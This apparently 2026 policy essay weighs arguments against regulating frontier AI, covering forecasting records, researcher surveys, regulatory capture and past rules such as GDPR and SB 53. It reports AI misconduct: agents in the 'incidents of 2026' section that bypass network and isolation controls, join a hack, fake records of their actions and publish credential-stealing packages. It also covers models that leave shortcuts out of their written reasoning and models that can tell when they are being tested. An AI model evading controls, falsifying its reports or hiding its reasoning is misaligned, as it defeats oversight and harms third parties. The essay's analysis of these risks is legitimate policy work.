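Training favours the highest score, so it teaches the model to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning. Google found and published the mistake, and cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. An optimist can fairly call this an example of testing and correction working. It worked because Google could detect the unstated shortcuts. A developer that watched only the 61% fall would have believed the problem was nearly solved.

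### The AI incidents of 2026

Other failures came to light outside the laboratory. In the Hugging Face incident of July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and some 700 joined the attack. Some faked the records of what they had done. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. The fullest legal analysis is *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by LawAI, a research organisation that studies AI law.

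OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time and had reduced their safeguards. Customers would have used a more restricted version, so the incident doesn't show how released models behave. But premise 2 assumes that developers can find faults safely during tests, and this test caused the harm.

LawAI also describes two incidents that became public later. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. It did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian one.

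OpenAI may not have broken any rule. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident seems to require physical damage in cases like these, though the European Commission interprets it more broadly. California's SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it kills or injures someone. These incidents therefore give a rough idea of what a company discloses when the law is unclear, and on this record OpenAI disclosed only part of what happened. That is a problem for premise 2, because other developers can't correct a fault they haven't heard about.

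### From the laboratory to the world

A model that passes every test can still fail in use. If a model fails in a fraction p of cases, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 cases. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it could still fail almost 300 times daily.

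This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. They may not, especially if a model can tell when it is being tested, and *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* predicts that capable models will be able to. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but this is weaker evidence about real use if the model could tell it was being tested.

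Experiments on misuse can overstate or understate the risk. Paid volunteers listen to a chatbot for longer than most people would, which exaggerates its influence. A laboratory trial can miss danger because it measures the average beginner. The danger comes from a few unusually able and persistent people, whom a group of 153 is unlikely to include. The organiser of the Active Site trial writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

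### Solvable, and solved in time

Suppose that the optimists are right and alignment has a technical solution. Premise 2 also requires researchers to find it before dangerous models arrive, and every leading developer to use it. The chance that all this happens is

P = P(solvable) × P(found in time, if solvable) × P(used by all, if found)

Multiplying chances of 95%, 70% and 70% gives only about 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can be almost certain that the problem is solvable and still expect it to go unsolved.

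One doubt is whether there is enough time. The blogger segyges, who argues against a pause, quotes an optimist who gives ordinary research "a good chance" of aligning agents like today's within ten years. That estimate is reassuring if dangerous AI is twenty years away, but many signatories of the July statement fear that AI will automate AI research much sooner.

In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes says he would be pessimistic even if there were an easy technical way to make AI controllable, because competing developers would have to coordinate to stay safe.

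Opponents of regulation can answer that customers don't want agents that attack strangers or lie about their work, and that OpenAI paused some of its development after July without being ordered to. This reply is strong for faults that customers notice, but much weaker for shortcuts that an agent doesn't disclose, which look like good work to the customer, and for rare accidents that harm people who aren't customers.

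Laws cannot change whether alignment is solvable, but they might improve the other two chances. Pacing would give researchers more time, but it risks the side effects that Belrose describes. A duty to test models and report failures would make careless companies do what careful ones already do. Her objection to a pause does not apply to that duty, because her argument relies on the feedback that test results and failure reports provide.

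## The claim that forecasts of danger are too unreliable to act on, and forecasting records

Nobody can run a controlled trial of human extinction, so people who want governments to slow AI because of that danger rely on forecasts. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that these forecasts are guesses and that governments shouldn't act on them. They reason roughly as follows:

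1. A state may limit people's freedom only for reasons it can justify to them.
2. A probability is such a reason only if it comes from similar past events, a reliable theory, or a forecaster with a proven record on such questions.
3. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have none of these behind them.
4. Experts also disagree so widely that reasonable people can reject any particular estimate.
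5. Therefore governments should not restrict AI development because of such estimates.

They have no objection to forecasts of narrower things, such as AI's effect on jobs, because people can check those within a few years.

### Why the estimates are guesses

Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of many similar drivers. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have looked at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these involved losing control of a machine cleverer than its makers. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend drawn from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk. That trend would describe today's AI, but people are worried about future systems.

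A forecast can rest on a good theory instead of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. Nobody can forecast the dangers of AI this way. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about where self-improving AI would probably lead.

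Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that even a good record may not justify trusting a forecaster who has no theory. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. If each answers a separate set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which is better under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Someone who gives one-in-a-million dangers a 1% probability could therefore have an excellent record.

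These numbers are so large partly because 99% of the questions have nothing to do with rare events. Suppose the second forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so 300 well-chosen questions would already expose the exaggeration. Their other objection is harder to answer. Skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to superintelligence, just as a record of calling elections correctly wouldn't make anyone an authority on alien landings.

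They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They set aside most reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify it. That follows from premise 1, but it means they have shown only that the estimates could be too high.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, since others can see who predicts AI progress well. The reply is convincing for forecasts that people can later check, but nobody would survive to check a correct forecast of extinction.

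### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence on forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields made predictions and tried to change one another's minds. Few people did change their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were:

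| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

This disagreement matters a great deal for pacing. Under the main assumptions used earlier for accelerationism, a one-year delay must reduce the risk by 0.37 percentage points to break even. A year of research would have to remove about an eighth of the risk if the experts' median is right, but nearly all of it if the superforecasters' median is right. Premise 4 is therefore a good objection to basing a delay on these numbers alone.

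Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who does use the estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have generally outperformed specialists. Since then 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have come due, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results. On AI, the superforecasters did worse. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

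| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a belief when evidence arrives, gives the size of the shift that the Olympiad result justifies:

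new odds = old odds × 8.6/2.3 ≈ old odds × 3.7

Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should now give the experts about a 79% chance. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their ratios would give 65 and raise the chance to more than 98%. But they are far from independent, because a forecaster who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four, so the right figure is probably much closer to 79%.

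The experts may also have been lucky on AI. Perhaps specialists expect fast progress in their own fields, which turned out to be right for AI. Progress on green technology was slow, and there the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. For example, their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Across all the questions resolved so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

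If the lesson did carry over to extinction, weighting the two medians equally would give a risk of about 1.7%, and giving the experts' median 79% of the weight would give 2.4%. That change is small compared with the range of estimates. Even so, it isn't justified, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views on long-term risks.

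There is a better way for progress to affect the estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity was about five times as likely if AI advanced rapidly as if it advanced slowly. Consider someone who accepts that ratio and calls the risk under slow progress r. At a 10% chance of rapid progress, the overall risk is

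0.9 × r + 0.1 × 5r = 1.4r

If events raise the chance of rapid progress to 70%, the risk becomes 3.8r, nearly three times as high. This calculation holds even if nobody is good at predicting catastrophes, but it doesn't determine whether r is 5% or one in a million.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of the field in 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Half gave a probability of 5% or more that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That outcome is broader than extinction, so headlines about a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity overstated the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to how the questions were framed.

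Narayanan and Kapoor add that researchers who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose one researcher in six replies, and half of those put the risk at 5% or more. The true share giving that answer could be anywhere from about 8%, if none of the others would have given it, to about 92%, if all of them would have. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says misunderstandings have made its methods look weaker than they are.

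In a second survey, researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes that most were not preoccupied with extinction. The two surveys' results are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation. The first survey is therefore weak evidence that the field is alarmed, and the second is weak evidence that it considers the risk negligible.

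In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that campaigners are not the only people who want a slower pace, though the figure combines support for two very different policies.

AI researchers have been poor at predicting their own field. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, in November 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters and the public also underestimated progress. Most members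 of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which includes Todd, expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April. But most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Some of the boldest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and called for a pause or substantial pacing of development.

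The group checks its own record, which few forecasters do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario had therefore overestimated the speed of progress, which most other people had underestimated.

The forecast dates also move a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasts little and felt "somewhat more confident" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They have since used METR's assessment of Anthropic to infer how much AI is speeding up progress. Yet even the most aggressive version of their August model had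 given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

Such a surprise could mean that the model was wrong, or that the inference is. Suppose a report like METR's had an 80% chance of appearing if the speed-up was that large, and a 20% chance if it was smaller. Starting from 4%, the chance that the speed-up is real is then

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 14%

These two likelihoods are invented, and someone who never trusted the model would start well above 4%. But people who trusted it in August have reason to be somewhat suspicious of the November figure.

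In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) reconsiders METR's findings after having largely endorsed them. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic may have sped up partly because it gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. The forecasts also assume that an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else, but METR's evidence covers only AI research. The second objection is stronger because it disputes the step that leads to superintelligence. Others have become much more alarmed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

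### What the public wants

A state that has to justify its rules to the people they bind might look to opinion polls. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. The Reuters/Ipsos poll that month also found that a majority favoured slowing down.

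The polls therefore contradict both the claim that voters want AI at full speed and the claim that they want all AI development to end. They don't settle whether people would support the Future of Life Institute's narrower ban on superintelligence, since someone can want better AI tools and still reject superintelligence. They also don't make premise 1 easier to satisfy, because a minority can have good reason to reject a belief that the majority shares.

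### Waiting, precaution and paying for evidence

If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is low. The first commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could then be confident that restricting AI development was "likely to increase x-risk", as they had written. They might have good practical objections to restrictions, but a claim that a policy raises or lowers the risk needs evidence too.

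Low estimates can also depend on the policies that opponents want to avoid. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity was unlikely because they expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws first. Their forecasts don't show that such laws are unnecessary, since they depend partly on those laws being passed.

Precaution has its own dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however small the chance that he exists. If the stakes are large enough, any invented probability can justify any restriction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) does not know how worried to be, but draws the more modest conclusion that more people should study the problem. If mathematicians could lower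 the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

A small example shows why studying it can be better than either waiting or acting at once. Suppose the risk of extinction is either 10% or 0.1%, with even odds, and that a one-year delay would remove a tenth of it but cost 30 million lives, as in the earlier break-even calculation. The net number of lives saved, on average, is:

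| Policy | If the risk is 10% | If the risk is 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and never delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay now | 52 million | −29 million | 11 million |
| Find out first, then decide | 52 million | 0 | 26 million |

If the chance of the higher risk is only one in four, delaying now loses 9 million lives on average, but finding out first still saves 13 million. The advantage of finding out first disappears if the evidence comes too late or can't distinguish the two cases. Real tests will never be this clear, and if Christiano is right, there may be only months to run them.

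Governments can act without a precise probability if they can judge whether the risk is above the level they will tolerate. In a survey of US national security leaders, described in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Their answers are subjective, and the survey closed before the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 became known.

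Rules requiring disclosure, outside testing and incident reports produce evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor support most such rules. The unreliability argument is therefore a strong objection to a long pause based on someone's estimate of extinction risk, but not to rules that would improve such estimates. A legislature could also decide in advance which test results would trigger pacing, so that the law didn't depend on a forecast date that may move by a year within a few months. It would then need an agency able to interpret the tests and willing to act on them.

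## The claim that governments regulate technology badly, and the record of past rules

Many opponents of AI regulation doubt that any government could build such an agency. They may grant that frontier AI is dangerous and still expect officials to misjudge the danger or end up serving the companies they oversee. Economists have studied these failures since the 1940s, and their work suggests the following argument:

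1. Officials can't gather the knowledge they would need to write good rules for frontier AI.
2. Companies and other organised groups bend rules to their own advantage.
3. Governments gain more from quick national benefits than from preventing distant or global harm.
4. Rules made under these conditions will do more harm than leaving developers to the market and the courts.
5. Therefore governments should not restrict frontier AI.

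Premises 1 to 3 describe tendencies, and few supporters of regulation deny that they are common. Premise 4 compares two imperfect arrangements, so supporting it requires evidence about how past rules have turned out.

### The knowledge problem

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek pointed out that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among millions of people. A shipping agent, for example, knows which steamers will sail half empty. No central office could collect all such facts, because many are local and soon out of date. Prices convey much of the needed information instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people everywhere use less of it without needing to know why.

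A writer for Econlib applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that the state should leave it alone, since prices contain more information than political decisions do. But a price reflects only the costs that buyers and sellers bear. If strangers would suffer most of the harm from an escaped AI system, the price of using the model would reflect almost none of that harm. Hayek accepted this kind of exception in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he allowed governments to ban poisonous substances and noted that factory owners don't bear all the damage from their smoke.

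Hayek's argument also assumes that somebody has the missing knowledge. His shipping agent knows about the half-empty steamer, but there may be nobody who knows what a new AI model will do, including the engineers who trained it, so leaving the decision to them doesn't solve the problem. Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation, makes a related point in AEI's *Regulating AI*, that guardrails presume people know which harms to look for. With a new medicine they have a good idea, because the patients who take it are the ones at risk and earlier testing suggests what dose is unsafe. This is a good objection to a detailed list of forbidden AI behaviour, but a weak one to a duty to report incidents, because reporting helps people find out what the harms are.

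Governments also find it hard to hire people who understand AI, as a paper from the Cato Institute argues, but they have had some success. In 2024 the US government appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to a senior post at its AI Safety Institute.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because a few firms share the gains while the losses are spread over many people. Suppose a rule that keeps out new competitors earns each of five companies an extra $100 million a year and costs each of 300 million customers $3. The customers lose $900 million in total and the companies gain only $500 million, but each company will pay lobbyists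 to defend the rule, and hardly any customer will bother to oppose it over $3.

Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that such rules often have sincere supporters too. He called his theory "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they gained customers when shops couldn't sell alcohol. Politicians could please the bootleggers while giving the Baptists' moral reasons in public. In the AI debate, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and the largest developers would be the bootleggers.

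A rule can give large companies an advantage because compliance takes a smaller share of their revenue. If compliance costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $50 million. California's SB 53 largely avoids this problem. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

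### Tabarrok's argument and Ngo's comment

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) uses these ideas to argue that people who fear AI should be especially wary of regulating it. Most victims of a global catastrophe would live abroad or in the future, so they can't vote in the next election. He says governments already run up debts and neglect climate change for this reason, and that they have strong motives to build military AI. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which governments restricted for civilian use while racing one another to build bombs.

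Tabarrok warns that successful lobbying can backfire. American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act in 1970, which requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. Tabarrok says the law now obstructs clean energy, because oil and gas projects have exemptions that wind and solar farms lack. When Altman warned senators about superhuman AI in 2023, one thought he was talking about jobs, and others wanted to discuss royalties for musicians.

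Readers of Tabarrok's essay raised several good objections. One said he had shown only that governments will regulate badly by default, which doesn't make it wrong to campaign for a particular good rule. Another said that restricting companies and building military AI are separate decisions, and that slower commercial research would slow military AI as well. A third asked why anyone would trust companies instead, when they care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer won't ruin his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This is true of soil because the buyer will own it, but damage to strangers lowers a company's value only if someone can make the company pay for it.

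Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, commented beneath Tabarrok's essay that supporters of regulation had written very little about how regulatory capture could raise the risk of extinction. He thought the rules favoured by the most pessimistic people might cause a catastrophe, for instance if governments were worse at alignment than companies. He also distrusted the reasoning that a bad remedy is worth trying because the world is doomed without it. He argued that people who expect doom should hope they are wrong, and that if they are, a drastic remedy could ruin a situation that would have turned out well.

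Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, replied that surgery also often goes badly, yet doctors operate on patients who would probably die without it. The comparison is fair, but the case for intervening then depends on how dangerous AI would be without it, and Ngo and Kokotajlo disagree about that. Kokotajlo still took regulatory capture seriously, and recalled having called it the most likely outcome. He therefore preferred rules that are hard to manipulate, such as a duty to tell the public what a company's internal systems can do. He also saw an advantage in a simple pause, since a complicated rule gives lobbyists more provisions to influence.

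### What the companies asked for in 2026

The companies' requests have changed with the political climate. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but within fifteen months OpenAI was lobbying against a safety measure, according to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Much of the industry fought SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill's successor, SB 53, lost safety and liability provisions after more lobbying. This record doesn't fit the idea that large developers always want regulation to keep out competitors, but it is consistent with Stigler's broader claim that industries tend to get the rules they want, which may be very weak.

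In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as cases where a model could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

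The companies' request for an antitrust exemption deserves more suspicion. They asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one so that they could slow development together, and the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less, and a shared slowdown could save the leaders money while protecting their lead. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they too want the companies to hold safety talks, under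 proper rules.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, accused Anthropic in 2025 of scaring people to capture its regulators. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, without asking for anything in return. He thinks product liability, rather than a system of official approval, should discipline AI companies (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union will try something similar when strict new liability rules take effect there on 9 December. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid damage they can afford to pay for, but as the discussion of insurance showed, it does much less to deter damage that exceeds their assets.

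Even if Sacks is right about the companies' motives, he may be wrong about the danger. In the late 1980s the chemical company DuPont supported an international treaty to phase out the gases known as CFCs. DuPont expected to sell substitutes, which made it a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, but CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer, and the treaty worked.

A company's motives do make its statements weaker evidence. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of calling for regulation if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it isn't, because regulation would help it either way. If the developer does call for regulation, someone who thought the danger was 20% likely to be real should raise that estimate only to about 27%. Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, should get much more weight.

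A company's self-interest is a good reason to examine the details of a proposal it supports. One useful test is whether complying would protect the company from lawsuits. The AI Now Institute criticises another Californian bill, SB 813, for letting developers certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as protection against lawsuits. Amodei's November outline would keep companies liable even when they have followed every rule, which a company seeking such protection would be unlikely to propose.

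### The EU's privacy law

Opponents of regulation also appeal to history, as the economist John Cochrane does in an essay summarised in *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*. Both sides can easily choose examples that suit them. Tabarrok's critics answered his example from environmental law with the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and CFCs. The cases below aren't a random sample either, but they show how different mechanisms work.

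*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed numbers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. The paper uses quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The number of available apps reached 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by about 32% by the end of 2018. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

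The law seems to have stopped good and bad apps at nearly the same rate, which suggests that developers could not predict which apps would succeed. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. They did not put a value on the extra privacy.

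Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) raised a strong objection to the claim that GDPR destroyed a third of all apps. They argued that Google had caused much of the drop by removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, about eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple's store, which the law also covered, lost only about a tenth of its apps.

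The evidence on new apps is better. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps fell by about half in Apple's store too, which Google's purge can't explain. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. But almost every app was subject to GDPR, so there was no good comparison group, and some of the decline might have happened anyway.

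GDPR is a serious reason to worry about broad rules that apply to small developers, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where a handful of companies spend billions of dollars and paperwork costs are unlikely to determine who enters the market.

### Nuclear construction costs

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that regulators made too expensive. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tested this in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, and reactors still under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident were especially expensive. Costs rose much less in several other countries, and in South Korea they fell. Delays are one of the main ways that regulation makes reactors more expensive, and the study understates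 their cost because it leaves out interest payments.

Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, broke down the cost of building American nuclear plants. Indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Workers at recent plants also got far less done per hour than the industry had expected.

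The effects of regulation and poor management are hard to separate, since a new safety rule may force engineers to redesign a half-built plant while workers wait. South Korea shows that a country can regulate reactors and still build them cheaply, especially if it keeps building the same design. The American experience suggests that changing rules during construction is particularly expensive. This is a concern for AI policy because AI rules need frequent revision to stay relevant. But reactors take many years to build, whereas AI developers release new models every few months, so a new rule could apply to the next model without disrupting the current one.

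### Encryption controls

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. For much of the decade companies could easily export software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits, so that American spies could still read foreigners' messages. A 40-bit key has

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours by using about 250 computers. If computing power for a given price doubles every 18 months, breaking such a key becomes 64 times cheaper in nine years. Officials had written a fixed number into a rule about a technology that was improving exponentially.

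The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, but many websites went on supporting the weak export versions of encryption. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian and colleagues showed that attackers could exploit this to break into supposedly secure connections to about 7% of the most popular encrypted sites. The rule was still weakening the security of ordinary people, including Americans, long after the reason for it had gone.

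SB 53 also depends on a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model while staying well below the threshold. But an outdated disclosure threshold does less damage than an outdated limit on key length, because it doesn't force anyone to make a worse product.

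### Aviation, a success and a failure

Aviation is usually considered a triumph of regulation, and Amodei models his testing proposal on it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement.

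Regulation is only part of the reason flying became safer. Engines, radar and flight simulators improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. But safety rules didn't prevent the industry from growing, and investigators helped every airline learn from accidents by publishing their causes.

The United States also had a second aviation regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which was one of Stigler's examples of capture. It decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services, and granted none. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the board's powers, and flying kept getting safer under the separate safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

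An AI licensing office could resemble either agency. If it asked only whether a model had passed published safety tests, it would be like the FAA. If it could also consider whether the country needed another developer, or divide a permitted amount of progress among existing companies, it would be much more like the Board. Controlling the pace of all frontier development may require dividing progress in this way, so the capture argument is stronger against pacing than against testing.

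Safety regulators can fail too. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. This shows how the knowledge problem can lead to capture, since a regulator that lacks expertise relies on the company's and then has trouble disagreeing with the company.

### AI laws in their first years

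SB 53 deliberately borrows expertise in the same way. It follows the "trust but verify" principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and gives officials the means to check those practices. They see this as a way to avoid choosing between early rules, which may lock in bad policies, and late ones, which may leave people unprotected.

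The law took effect in January 2026, and its first year revealed two weaknesses, one of which is enforcement. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times. In May OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI assessed the models under another of its frameworks, but that framework has no category for loss of control. The company says it is confident that it complies.

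The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, which is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's heaviest duties and a far smaller share of OpenAI's. GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue, and European authorities had imposed more than €1.6 billion in GDPR fines by April 2022.

The law's other weakness is its coverage. State officials said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. California's experience so far therefore supports premises 1 and 2, but opponents of regulation seldom mention failures of this kind. The law has required too little of companies, partly because they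 lobbied to weaken it.

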